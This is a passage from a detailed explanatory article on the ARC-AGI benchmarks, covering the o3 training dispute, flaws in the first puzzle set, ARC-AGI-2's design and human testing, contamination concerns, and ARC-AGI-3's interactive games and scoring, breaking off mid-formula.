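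Critics objected mainly to the comparison with other models. The Foundation's post compared o3's 75.7% with GPT-4o's 5%, but OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC puzzles, while the Foundation had tested GPT-4o and Claude without extra training. OpenAI did not publish a score for o3 without the ARC training, which would have shown how much that training contributed to the gap.

They also pointed out that o3 had practised on this kind of puzzle because people decided it should. A machine that can handle a new kind of problem only after its developers have trained it on similar ones will fail at the many kinds that nobody thought of. This objection to Chollet's announcement rests on his own requirement of developer-aware generalisation, since OpenAI had not seen the 100 puzzles but already knew the kind of puzzle.

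OpenAI staff denied fine-tuning o3 for ARC. Fine-tuning usually means training a finished model further for one purpose, so ARC tasks could still have been part of o3's general training. Critics replied that the stage at which o3 was trained on ARC tasks makes little difference to its score.

The Foundation had disclosed the training in the announcement, where it labelled the model "tuned" and said that it had not yet tested a version without ARC training and could not tell how much the training had helped. The rules also allowed OpenAI to do this, because Chollet had published the training set for people to use. Competition entrants trained on the same tasks, and nobody accused them of cheating. But nobody took their scores as a sign that their small, specialised systems were more intelligent than o1-preview, whereas many people read o3's score as a sign of general intelligence.

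Even language models that were not deliberately trained on ARC have had some exposure to it. ARC Prize noted that many of them train on data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which contains the public evaluation answers and the programs of past competitors. This weakens the contrast between o3 and the others but doesn't remove it, since scattered files in a huge body of text prepare a model much less than training on 300 puzzles does.

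The released o3, which OpenAI had not trained directly on ARC, gives some idea of how much the practice helped. At the medium setting it scored 53%, about three times o1-preview's score. It failed to return 7 of the 100 tasks, which the Foundation marked wrong, so it could have scored at most 60%. Most of the improvement over o1-preview therefore seems not to have depended on deliberate practice. The cheaper o3-preview run scored 16 to 23 points higher than the released model, but the published results are not enough to tell how much of that gap came from the practice, the additional computing or other differences between the models. The critics were right that 75.7% overstated what o3 could do with a kind of puzzle OpenAI had not prepared it for, but probably wrong if they thought practice explained most of the result.

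### Faults in the puzzle set

By the end of 2024 the Foundation had its own complaints about the benchmark, including that many of the tasks could be solved by brute force. It counted 49% of the private tasks as solved by at least one team in the 2020 competition, when all of those teams were using some form of brute-force program search. The Foundation's remark that brute force could reach 50% is based on this combined figure. No single program came close to it, and the winner scored about 20%. Solving a puzzle is poor evidence of intelligence if blind search can find its rule, and this was true of almost half the set.

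Programs solved more of the set in 2024. The winning competition entry scored 53.5% on the private set using test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples of the puzzle it is solving. A large combination of low-compute competition entries could score 81% on the same set, according to ARC Prize.

The private set also had only 100 tasks, which the Foundation had not changed since 2019, and entrants had submitted programs to it about 10,000 times. Each submission returned a score, which revealed a little about the hidden tasks. If a team added a routine for completing symmetrical patterns and its score rose from 30 to 32, it would learn that the private set contained a couple of such puzzles and that similar routines were worth working on. Over thousands of submissions, with entrants building on each other's published code, programs could become tuned to those particular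 100 tasks. ARC Prize described this as a risk and did not claim to have observed it.

With 100 tasks, luck also has a large effect on scores. If a program can solve half of all puzzles of this kind, its score on a random 100 will typically be off by about five points. A team that tries many versions and keeps the one with the highest score is partly selecting for luck.

The sets also differed in difficulty, although Chollet had meant all the evaluation sets to be equally hard. ARC Prize found this when it ran past winners on the new semi-private set. The 2020 winner scored 39% on the public evaluation tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize offered four possible reasons: small samples, models that had seen the public answers, solutions overfitted to the public tasks, and a lack of calibration, since Chollet had made the public set first and nobody had matched the sets for difficulty.

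Two of these reasons don't explain the 2020 winner's 22-point gap. The program was hand-written, so it had not learned the answers from the internet, and the gap is far too large to be chance on sets of 400 and 100 tasks. Either the hidden tasks were harder or the program's author had tailored it to the public ones. Chollet has said that he made the hidden tasks last and unintentionally made them more varied. However, Greenblatt's system scored 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private set, which is difficult to explain if the hidden tasks were much harder for everyone. Both causes probably contributed. Scores on the public and hidden tasks are not comparable, and much of the reporting on ARC before 2025 mixed the two.

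The Foundation had been preparing a second version since 2022 and promised that a future version would formally match the difficulty of its sets. ARC Prize now plans a new version of the benchmark about once a year, because testing commercial models gradually exposes the semi-private tasks.

### Scores in late 2026

ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the best models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the semi-private tasks in July 2026. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and three of Google's Gemini 4 models had all reached exactly 98.5%, which means they lost credit for one and a half tasks out of 100. The identical scores from three companies' models suggest that all of these models fail the same one or two puzzles, perhaps because the examples in those puzzles allow more than one rule.

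One of the Foundation's checks for leaks, watching whether the gap between public and semi-private scores narrows, also stops working when scores are this high. Claude Opus 5 missed only five of the 400 public evaluation tasks at its highest setting, and its public score was about one point above its semi-private score. A gap that small could mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked or that the model can solve nearly all the tasks.

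Smaller models still score very differently on the test. In October 2026 Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0%, Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0%, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7%, not far above o1-preview's score two years earlier.

The cost has fallen even more sharply than scores have risen. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model in July 2026 that scored 89.0% at two cents per task, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. Nineteen months earlier, o3-preview scored 87.5% at about $4,560 per task, roughly 200,000 times as much. Part of that saving may come from training on similar puzzles, and the price per task does not include the cost of that training.

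## ARC-AGI-2: harder puzzles, tested on people first

The Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The Foundation kept the old format so researchers could continue using their software, but changed the choice of puzzles and the checks each one had to pass to be included.

### Answers to the faults of version 1

Program search had solved almost half of the first version's private tasks in the 2020 competition. For the new evaluation sets, according to the Foundation's *ARC-AGI-2* page, the designers removed every task that any team had solved in that competition. They also wrote tasks that combine several rules, because searching through combinations takes a lot of computation. A library of 100 grid operations gives 100 possible one-step rules but a million possible three-step rules.

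Older solvers scored far lower on ARC-AGI-2. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* reports that the 2020 winner fell from 17% on the first version's semi-private tasks to 1.6% on the second's. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the winner relied on search and the new test left out tasks that search had solved. But the 2024 winner, which used test-time training, fell from 56% to 2.5%, even though nobody had removed the tasks it could solve.

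During the competition, entrants see scores from the semi-private tasks, so they can no longer learn about the private set from repeated submissions. The designers put newly written tasks in the hidden sets where they could and left previously published ones public. Reviewers compared candidate tasks side by side and removed overlap between pairs that a single program would probably solve.

The sets in version 1 had differed in difficulty. To match them in version 2, the designers calculated the share of human testers who got each task completely right, then distributed the tasks so that the average share differed by no more than one percentage point between the public evaluation, semi-private and private sets. The 1,000 public training tasks were not matched this way and range from very easy to very hard.

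The Foundation also began publishing the cost per task beside every score. It reasoned that brute force would solve any ARC puzzle given unlimited computing, so a score alone shows little about efficiency. It measured efficiency in money because human and machine work can both be priced. The leaderboard plots score against cost and connects the points for the same model at different reasoning settings. One drawback is that a model looks more efficient as soon as its company cuts prices.

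### How the tasks got harder

A typical rule in version 1 was a single change to the whole grid, such as objects falling down. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, most of those tasks needed only one or two steps of reasoning, and systems succeeded on fewer than 10% of the ones that needed several. Version 2 tasks generally have larger grids, more objects and more ideas.

In one published task, number 898e7135, the input grid has a rectangular framed area containing holes of various shapes, with coloured objects elsewhere. The solver has to notice that the output shows only the framed area, crop the grid to it, then resize each object and place it in the hole of the same shape. Anyone who knows a child's shape-sorting toy will probably get the idea quickly, but drawing the answer accurately takes a while.

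This task is much harder for a program search than three easy tasks in a row. A program that correctly cuts out the framed area and then stops reproduces none of the examples, so a search that keeps only programs with perfect output gets no signal that the cutting step is right. It has to find the cutting, rescaling and placing together.

Other tasks require applying one rule repeatedly, with each step depending on the last. In task cbebaa4b, the solver places shapes one after another, and the position and orientation of each depend on where the previous one went. Because errors compound, a solver that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish ten steps correctly only about 60% of the time.

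Some rules change with context. In task b5ca7ac4, the solver stacks each shape on the left or right side of the grid, depending on the colour of its outline. The Foundation found that AI systems tended to fixate on surface patterns and miss the context that determined which rule applied.

The designers also used symbols whose meaning exists only inside one puzzle. In task e3721c99, coloured rectangles with holes in them serve as a key, and each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes, whatever the shape's outline. The AI systems the Foundation studied checked for symmetry, mirroring and connected parts, but didn't assign meaning to the symbols.

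People learn to read a key from maps and charts, so it is debatable whether this skill belongs to Core Knowledge. In the Foundation's tests on people, success had no clear relationship with occupation, mathematical background or experience with technology or puzzles. That suggests the tasks don't reward specialist training, but the participants had probably all seen a map key before.

### What the human testers did

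Version 1 had no official human baseline for its hidden tasks beyond two people's scores of 97% and 98%. For version 2, the Foundation tested 407 people between November 2024 and May 2025, mostly in San Diego. They worked alone at computers in a conference room, at most 34 at a time, and received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, not counting any they viewed for five seconds or less.

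A task was kept only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. About a third of the tasks tested had more than one test grid, and for these, solving one of the grids was enough at this stage. Testers also found a few solved examples with stray wrong cells, which they ignored. The designers corrected these errors, which mattered for programs that must reproduce every example exactly.

The Foundation's headline figure for people, 100%, is the share of tasks that at least two people solved, not any one person's score. Several other figures in circulation measure different things.

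| Human figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks in the final test that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Successful attempts at the final tasks, averaged task by task |
| 66% | Successful attempts at single test grids, pooled |
| 62% | Successful attempts at all candidate grids, including those the designers later rejected |
| 60% | Average human score that the Foundation published at launch |

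None of these is the average human score on the semi-private set, which the Foundation uses to score commercial models. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that average from a chart in the Foundation's paper. An average of about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task, and the Foundation had said that about nine or ten attempted each one, which gives 53% or lower. That may be too low, because the total of 13,405 attempts works out to only 7.3 per test grid, and 4.8 solvers out of 7.3 would be 66%. The average person's score on the semi-private tasks is probably between half and two-thirds.

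The post also points out that the pay encouraged people to skip hard puzzles, because they had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each one they solved. More patient testers might have scored higher. But the rule that two people must succeed lets in some puzzles that most people can't do. A task that only one person in nine could solve would still have about a one-in-four chance of passing if nine people tried it.

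Some tasks might also have more than one reasonable answer. The Foundation acknowledged at launch that some tasks are ambiguous on purpose, which is one reason it allows two attempts. The LessWrong author thought difficulty was the more likely cause of the low human scores, but still predicted that no model would ever score above 95%. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026, missing the equivalent of about five of the 120 tasks. If ambiguity had caused most of the human failures, even a perfect solver should have missed more than that, unless the model had learned from the public puzzles which answers the designers tend to prefer.

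The reported times for people to solve a version 2 task also differ. The paper on version 2 gives an average of about 160 seconds, while *ARC-AGI-3* gives about 300, compared with 30 for version 1. If the shorter time is per test grid rather than per task, the average per task would be about 220 seconds, because some tasks have several grids. Version 2 tasks take people perhaps five to ten times as long as version 1 tasks.

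### Scores and costs, March 2025 to November 2026

At launch the Foundation put the human cost at $17 per task, which included the attendance fee and the $5 reward, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. The remaining $12 implies that people got through roughly ten to twelve tasks in a session. Johnivan (2025), in *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*, listed the first machine scores, and ARC Prize (2025) published most of the December figures. The table also includes later results from the Foundation and the GPT-5.2 and Gemini Deep Think scores from the LessWrong post.

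| Date | System | Type | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Single pass | 0.0% | $0.29 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Single pass | 1.3% | $0.004 |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.3% | $0.08 |
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | Reasoning | 3.0% | – |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Reasoning | 37.6% | $2.20 |
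| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Reasoning | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's refinement loop | Reasoning, with added software | 54% | $31 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini Deep Think | Reasoning | 85% | – |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | Reasoning | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Reasoning | 90.4% | – |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Reasoning | 93.8% | – |
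| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Reasoning | 94.2% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Reasoning | 95.8% | – |

Scores from the first months of ARC-AGI-2 are almost no use for ranking models. The Foundation treats anything below 5% as noise, and o3's 3.0% amounts to between three and four tasks. The scores do show how much harder the new test was, since the same o3 scored 53% on version 1. Reasoning models had pulled ahead of single-pass models on version 1 by late 2024, but both scored close to zero on version 2.

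People's lead over the models lasted well under a year. By December 2025 the best models roughly matched the average human tester, and a few months later Gemini Deep Think scored far above any estimate of that average. Competition entries, which run on much smaller hardware, were about a year behind.

The designers wanted ARC-AGI-2 to separate systems over a wider range, and for a while it did. In ARC Prize's results for the second half of 2026, models that scored between 90% and 95% on version 1 ranged from about 60% to 78% on version 2. But the top models are now close to the maximum score. GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are two points apart, a difference of two or three tasks, which is too small to rank them.

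The Foundation's forecasts about efficiency have held up less well than its test. At launch it said that scaling up existing methods would not be enough to beat ARC-AGI-2. In January 2026, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* that engineering was now the main obstacle to the accuracy needed for the Grand Prize, but that matching human efficiency still needed new scientific ideas. Six months later, ARC Prize measured DeepSeek's model at 61.4% for four cents a task, about the average person's score at roughly one four-hundredth of the Foundation's human cost. Poetiq's system had cost nearly 800 times as much for a lower score the previous December. If efficiency is measured in money, the gap closed very quickly. The Foundation could reply that the models were cheap because the learning had already happened in training, as it had suspected.

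### The case that training had covered the puzzles

Chollet and colleagues think keeping the test tasks secret is no longer enough, because reasoning models can adapt to puzzles somewhat different from anything in their training. Practice on enough similar puzzles can therefore prepare a model for hidden ones.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a company could provide that practice. A model would invent and solve ARC-style puzzles, and the company would check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeat the process with the improved model. Checking is easy because a proposed rule either reproduces a puzzle's solved examples or doesn't. After enough rounds, the model might need little or no adaptation for a new puzzle.

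One of the repairs to version 1 made this easier. The designers made the public and hidden evaluation tasks statistically alike so that scores would be comparable, but this also means that a model can prepare well for one set by practicing on the other. The Foundation now advises designers to make hidden tasks differ in kind from anything published, which makes scores on the two sets less comparable.

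Its main direct evidence comes from tests of Google's Gemini 3. The Foundation gave the model grids of whole numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think still wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC assigns those colours to 3 and 6. The assignment is arbitrary, and a model picking two of the ten colours at random would get both right about once in 90 tries.

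The clue is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training and recognised the format from the numbers alone, but it is much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. The public tasks, along with much code and commentary about them, have been online since 2019, so a model could learn the colour code from ordinary web pages without its makers generating any puzzles. Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't help anyone find a rule. The clue does not show that hidden tasks had leaked, and Chollet and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it raised the scores.

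Comparing public and hidden scores doesn't settle it either. The Foundation expects them to differ by less than one point if there is no overfitting. In ARC Prize's results, Claude Opus 5 at its highest setting scored 95% on the public evaluation tasks (114 of 120) and 90.4% on the semi-private ones. The model may have seen some of the public answers, though a difference of five or six tasks could also be luck. Training on millions of similar puzzles wouldn't show up in this comparison, because it would raise both scores equally.

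The poor first results of strong puzzle-solving models on an unfamiliar kind of task are more persuasive evidence, though indirect. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. A general ability to work out new rules should have carried over better than that. However, the games also require exploration and a long memory, and their scoring penalises wasted moves, so practice on grids cannot explain the whole gap. Practice on generated puzzles does work, and the winners of the 2025 competition relied on it openly. Training of this kind, deliberate or not, seems likely to explain a substantial part of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores, but nobody outside the companies can say how large a part.

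### Why the Foundation moved on from static puzzles

Chollet and colleagues concluded from 2025 that reasoning models could reliably automate a kind of task if their training covered the relevant knowledge and something could check their answers. Grid puzzles meet both conditions, and a model can check its answers against each puzzle's solved examples. A third set of grids would also have met both conditions, however hard the puzzles were.

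The Foundation began working on ARC-AGI-3 around the middle of 2025, when scores on version 2 were still low, so saturation was not its only reason for making a new version. Static puzzles also leave out much of what people do when they face something new. In a grid puzzle, the designer has already chosen the examples that reveal the rule and told the solver what to produce. The solver only needs what the *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls modelling, turning observations into a general account of how something works. The paper argues that a test should also cover finding information by acting, working out the goal without being told, and planning how to reach it.

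Interaction also offered a better measure of efficiency than money. Everyone who attempts a grid puzzle sees the same few examples, so grid puzzles can't measure whether one solver needed less evidence than another. In a game, solvers use each move to gather information as well as to get closer to winning, so the number of moves partly shows how much evidence they needed.

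## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The falling-cells puzzle came with two solved examples. The one with a grey obstacle shows that not every cell drops to the bottom row. An ARC-AGI-3 game built on the same rule would not include that example, so the player would have to notice the grey cell, suspect that it mattered, and drop something on it to find out.

The paper *ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities that such a game tests: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution.

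Exploration means getting information by acting. Every experiment costs a move, so a good player picks experiments that settle something.

Modelling is the one ability the grid puzzles already tested, but there a solver only needed a rule that produced the test grid. In a game, the player has to work out the rules well enough to predict what each action will do in situations that haven't come up yet.

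Goal-setting is entirely new. The only feedback is that a level ends when the player wins it. Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that language models in early tests often decided they were playing Battleships or Pac-Man and could not abandon the idea. A player can also win without knowing why. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) describes an agent that cleared the first level of the game wa30 on the theory that it contained pushable boxes, then failed the next level by relying on the same theory.

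Planning and execution means finding a sequence of moves that reaches the goal, and changing the plan when something unexpected happens. A grid puzzle needs only one answer, and the solver can't use up energy or lose a life while working it out.

The benchmark gives one score for all four abilities, so a low score doesn't show which one was missing. An experiment in *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two of them, understanding a game and planning. In its harness, a language model writes its understanding of a game as a program, checks the program against the moves made so far, and uses the program to search for a good plan. Without the search tools, the model's program for the game ls20 still predicted all 252 recorded moves correctly at the start of level 5. The model understood the game well enough but planned badly, taking 233 moves to finish that level, compared with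 65 when it had the search tools.

### One turn of play

At each turn, the game sends a frame, which is the current grid written as whole numbers from 0 to 15, and a list of the actions it accepts. If something slides or falls, the game sends several frames in a row to animate the movement. The player chooses an action, and the game sends the next frame. ARC Prize's documentation defines the actions as follows.

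| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Keys 1 to 4 | Usually up, down, left and right |
| Key 5 | Varies by game, for example select, rotate or attach |
| Click | Selects one of the 4,096 cells |
| Undo | Takes back the last move, in games that support it |
| Reset | Restarts the current level |

No game has to use all of these. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) counts 4 possible moves per turn in games that use only the direction keys, 4,096 in games that use only clicks, and 4,100 in games that combine the two. The player knows that clicking is allowed but not which cells respond. A person who sees a dozen objects on the screen has about a dozen clicks to consider, while a program that receives the screen only as numbers has thousands.

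The game doesn't change between turns, and only moves sent to it count towards the score. A model can think for ten minutes, or run a program to analyse everything it has seen, without penalty. But experimenting in the game takes actions. According to *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), even a reset counts as an action, and an agent can't return to a finished level or restart the whole game for a better run.

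The Foundation's prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." but does not explain what winning means. People get the same information as models, according to the Foundation, but the controls may give people a small advantage. On the website they can use the arrow keys and can probably guess what the up arrow will do, while Wu and colleagues' agent saw only names such as ACTION1.

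A single full-size frame contains 4,096 numbers, so a full record of a hundred turns contains more than 400,000. A model can't easily keep all of that in context, so it has to select what to write down. The Foundation's 2025 list of abilities included memory, but the final list of four does not, although a player who forgets the early levels will struggle in the later ones.

### One game, level by level

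Each game has a four-character code instead of a descriptive name, because a name could give away the goal. In ls20, one of the public games, the player carries a symbol around a map. To finish a level, the player must change the symbol to match a target and then reach that target before running out of energy.

Level 1 is a tutorial. The player learns to move by pressing the direction keys, and touching one object on the map changes the symbol the player carries. The exit works only after the symbol matches. A player who walks straight to the exit uses a few moves to learn that reaching it is not enough.

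The screen also shows a countdown of the remaining moves. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, wrote a solver for the game by hand and found that people automatically read a row of small purple dots as a countdown, while a program has to be given that rule explicitly. The designers allow only Core Knowledge and ban cultural conventions, but energy meters and extra lives (ls20 gives the player three) are conventions of video games. Anyone can work out the countdown by watching dots disappear, but experienced game players already know what the dots mean.

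Level 2 adds places to refuel that each work only once. In the *Schema* experiments, an agent without the harness's step-by-step checks assumed it could reuse them. It carried on for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, went back to a used one and ran out of energy.

Level 3 adds an object that changes the symbol's colour. By level 5, an object that rotates the symbol moves around the map, so the player has to reach it at the right moment and still have enough energy to get to the target. The 2025 preview had eight levels, the last of which showed only part of the map. The released version has seven.

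Each addition is simple, but it multiplies the number of possible situations. If the map has 100 squares and the symbol can face four ways, there are 400 situations. Four colours make that 1,600. Two refuelling places, each either used or unused, make it 6,400, and a rotating object that moves along a track of ten squares makes it 64,000. Rudakov and colleagues wrote a program that systematically tries every action in every situation it reaches, and it got stuck at level 3 of ls20 because there were too many situations to try. A person can skip nearly all of them by working out what the colour changer is for, which the program doesn't do.

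Each ARC-AGI-3 game has at least six levels and more than one mechanic. The designers rejected games whose later levels were merely bigger, so only part of what a player learns on one level applies to the next. For example, Wu and colleagues' agent wrote simulators of the game su15 as it played. When it moved from level 5 to level 6, it kept the five functions that contained the general rules and replaced four others, including the one for the winning condition.

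### The 2025 preview

The Foundation tested the format with the public before building most of the games. On 17 July 2025 it released three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. In ft09 the player changes a grid until it meets visual constraints, and in vc33 the player uses switches to move material between containers until certain blocks line up with their marks. The Foundation held back three more games for a competition with a $7,500 prize pool, announced in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*.

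More than 1,200 people played over 3,900 games in the first month, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). The competition received 12 entries, and the Foundation tested eight of them on the hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen. It scored 12.58% and used about 256,000 moves.

Some games could be beaten by trying actions more or less at random. Rudakov and colleagues found that a program pressing random buttons solved six levels of the three hidden games within 4,000 moves per game. The best entry built on a language model solved five. Their systematic search, which did no learning, solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels across all six games in eight-hour runs.

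The ranking also favoured persistence, because the Foundation ranked entries by the number of levels they finished. Rudakov's program came third with 12 levels after 278,000 moves, and Fluxonian came fifth with five levels after fewer than 12,000. On the Foundation's trial measure of efficiency, Fluxonian scored 8.04% and Rudakov's program 3.64%. For the full release, the Foundation scored entries on efficiency.

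| What the preview showed | What the Foundation did |
|---|---|
| Players wanted to take back a move | Added undo to some games |
| Users didn't know which actions a game accepted | Listed the available actions at every turn |
| Developers wanted to train agents on their own computers | Released the game engine for offline use |
| Brute-force runs produced recordings of tens of gigabytes | Planned limits on the length of runs |
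| Random search solved some levels | Tested later games with random play |
| Online players might have practised before logging in | Measured people in supervised sessions instead |

Five of the six preview games are now among the 25 public ones. Rudakov's search cleared the most levels on the missing game, as66, seven of them within 4,000 moves. That may be why the Foundation dropped it.

### The studio

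The Foundation had planned about 100 games and ended up with 135. Its 2025 *ARC-AGI-3* web page says work began in early 2025, while other accounts say mid-2025. Kamradt said the Foundation started with a lead designer and one engineer and eventually had to hire eleven game developers. It first used Unity, a commercial tool for making games, but found it too slow for such simple graphics and wrote its own engine in Python that could run at least 1,000 frames per second.

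Every game went through four stages. The developer wrote a half-page description for the rest of the team to criticise, then built a prototype for colleagues to play. Next, outside testers who had never seen the game tried it. Games they couldn't finish went back for more work, and the Foundation assigned each of the others to one of its sets. The Foundation had expected each developer to finish one game before starting another, but developers got more done with three or four games at different stages, because ideas came slowly and coming up with a new game was often harder than programming it.

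The design rules exclude numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, and conventions such as green for "go". No game should resemble an existing video game, and each should take a person no more than about 20 minutes to finish.

The games also have to differ from each other. To check this, the designers test whether one program could solve both games in a pair with at least 50% less code than two separate programs. This test is lenient. If each separate solution has 1,000 lines, the designers would flag the pair only if a joint program needed 1,000 lines or fewer, which is no more than one game needs by itself. If the two solutions shared 80% of their code, a joint program would need about 1,200 lines and the pair would pass. The test catches near-copies, but the Foundation has to rely on its designers' judgement to spot subtler overlap.

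### Checks against luck

Before outsiders saw a game, software played it with random moves, up to a million of them, and the game passed only if this beat no level after the tutorial. Another run of the same length checked for crashes and corrupted frames. The software also replayed recordings of known wins and losses to confirm that the game always behaved the same way.

The studio also calculated the odds of winning by luck. The software builds a graph of the level, in which each node is a situation and each link is an action leading from one situation to another. When two different routes lead to the same situation, the graph merges them. If every action is equally likely, the chance of winning from any situation is the average of the chances from the situations its actions lead to:

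$$p(s) = \frac{1}{|A(s)|} \sum_{a \in A(s)} p(\mathrm{next}(s,a))$$

Here A(s) is the set of actions available in situation s, and p is 1 for a win and 0 for a final loss. If a level is too large to map completely, counting all unexplored situations as losses gives a lower limit on the odds, and counting them all as wins gives an upper limit.

The studio accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries. For example, if a level required one exact sequence of presses on four direction keys, and any wrong press ended the try, the sequence would need at least seven presses. Random play would solve a six-press level once in 4,096 tries and a seven-press level once in 16,384.

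The tutorial levels seem to be exempt from the limit on random wins. Random play beats the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries, about 28 times as often as the limit allows. The paper says occasional lucky wins are acceptable on a first level, which exists to show players the controls.

The limit is much less effective against a systematic search that remembers what it has tried. If a wrong press in the imagined seven-press level sent the player back to the start instead, random play would be just as hopeless, but a systematic searcher would need at most three wrong presses for each correct key and would finish within 91 presses. The scoring has to counter this kind of brute force by giving little credit to a player who needs far more moves than a person.

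### Human testing

The Foundation tested members of the general public on the games three days a week at a centre in San Francisco, without telling them that the sessions had anything to do with AI. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Staff prompted them to stop after 20 minutes on one game and cut them off after 30. Each person had one attempt per game but could restart the current level at any time.

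The paper reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts. The ARC Prize Foundation's April 2026 study, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, reports 458 participants, and neither explains the difference. The benchmark includes only a third as many games as the Foundation tested, though some of the candidates may have been earlier versions of games that the developers later revised.

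About ten people tried each game. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them, working independently, finished every level the first time they played. The claim that humans score 100% is based on this rule, as it was for ARC-AGI-2. The study gives results for each of the 25 public games.

| Game | Levels | People who played | People who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 |
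| sc25 | 6 | 15 | 10 |
| ls20 | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| lp85 | 8 | 54 | 15 |
| g50t | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| All 25 public games | 183 | 342 | 145 |

Players finished the game in 42% of attempts. Sixteen of the 25 games were each finished by at least five people, and the other nine by two to four. Some players who failed came close, including four who completed eight of the nine levels of bp35. In ls20, five of the 13 players got no further than the second level.

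These figures probably understate what people can do with patience. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, well short of the time limit, which means many people quit before time ran out. As in the ARC-AGI-2 sessions, the pay encouraged them to move on from difficult games. The Foundation excluded the sessions of people who raced through games with little effort. It also didn't count tries of 30 actions or fewer, which removes some people who gave up almost at once and so raises the success rate. Even so, most first-time players don't finish the games, so "easy for humans" is a generous description.

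The number of moves a typical successful tester needed on each level became the human baseline for scoring. The Foundation also published step-by-step recordings of all 342 attempts at the public games.

### Why the hidden games are different

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games and, if the hidden games have about as many levels as the public ones, roughly 1,000 levels, fewer than the "hundreds of games" and "thousands of levels" in ARC Prize's launch announcement, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

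ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 55 games in each hidden set, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has more than nine public tasks for every task in each of its hidden sets. Practice on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks could prepare a model for the hidden ones, so the Foundation meant ARC-AGI-3's public games only as a demonstration. It chose public games that were clear and fun, left out many of the mechanics in the hidden games, and gave the hidden sets a wider range. Learning the public games thoroughly should therefore help a model little on the hidden ones. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, told Push to Talk that the games were too dissimilar for such training to carry over.

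Developers can't learn much about their systems from the public games, because a good score may reflect familiarity with those 25 games, and a bad one may reflect a few unusual games. The Foundation never reports public scores on its official leaderboard.

The separation protects against copying the public games, but it doesn't stop companies from practicing on new ones. The Foundation's engine is free to download, runs more than 2,000 frames per second, and comes with a worked example of how to write a game. A company could use it to generate practice games in the right format, with a built-in check on whether the player has won. Making them varied enough to cover the hidden mechanics would be harder, given how much trouble the studio had thinking of new games. Kamradt said the Foundation asks model makers whether they have trained on ARC and publishes their answers, but it has to rely on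 them to tell the truth.

Donkers expected that only a system built on a completely new paradigm would master the games. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the semi-private set under the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

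## How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% is its Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), not the share of games it won or levels it finished. RHAE depends on how far an agent gets in each game and how many actions it uses compared with a person.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines an action as a turn in which the agent sends a command, move or input that affects the game's state. Reasoning steps, tool calls and "retries" do not count as actions. "Retries" presumably means repeated requests to the model, because restarting a level does count.

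### From moves to a percentage

The Foundation scores each level separately. The human baseline for a level is the upper median of the action counts of only those first-time players who finished it. This is the middle count when the number of players is odd and the higher of the two middle counts when it is even, so the third-lowest count is the baseline for either four or five players. The baselines for two levels of the same game can come from different people.

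If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the agent took to finish it, the level score is

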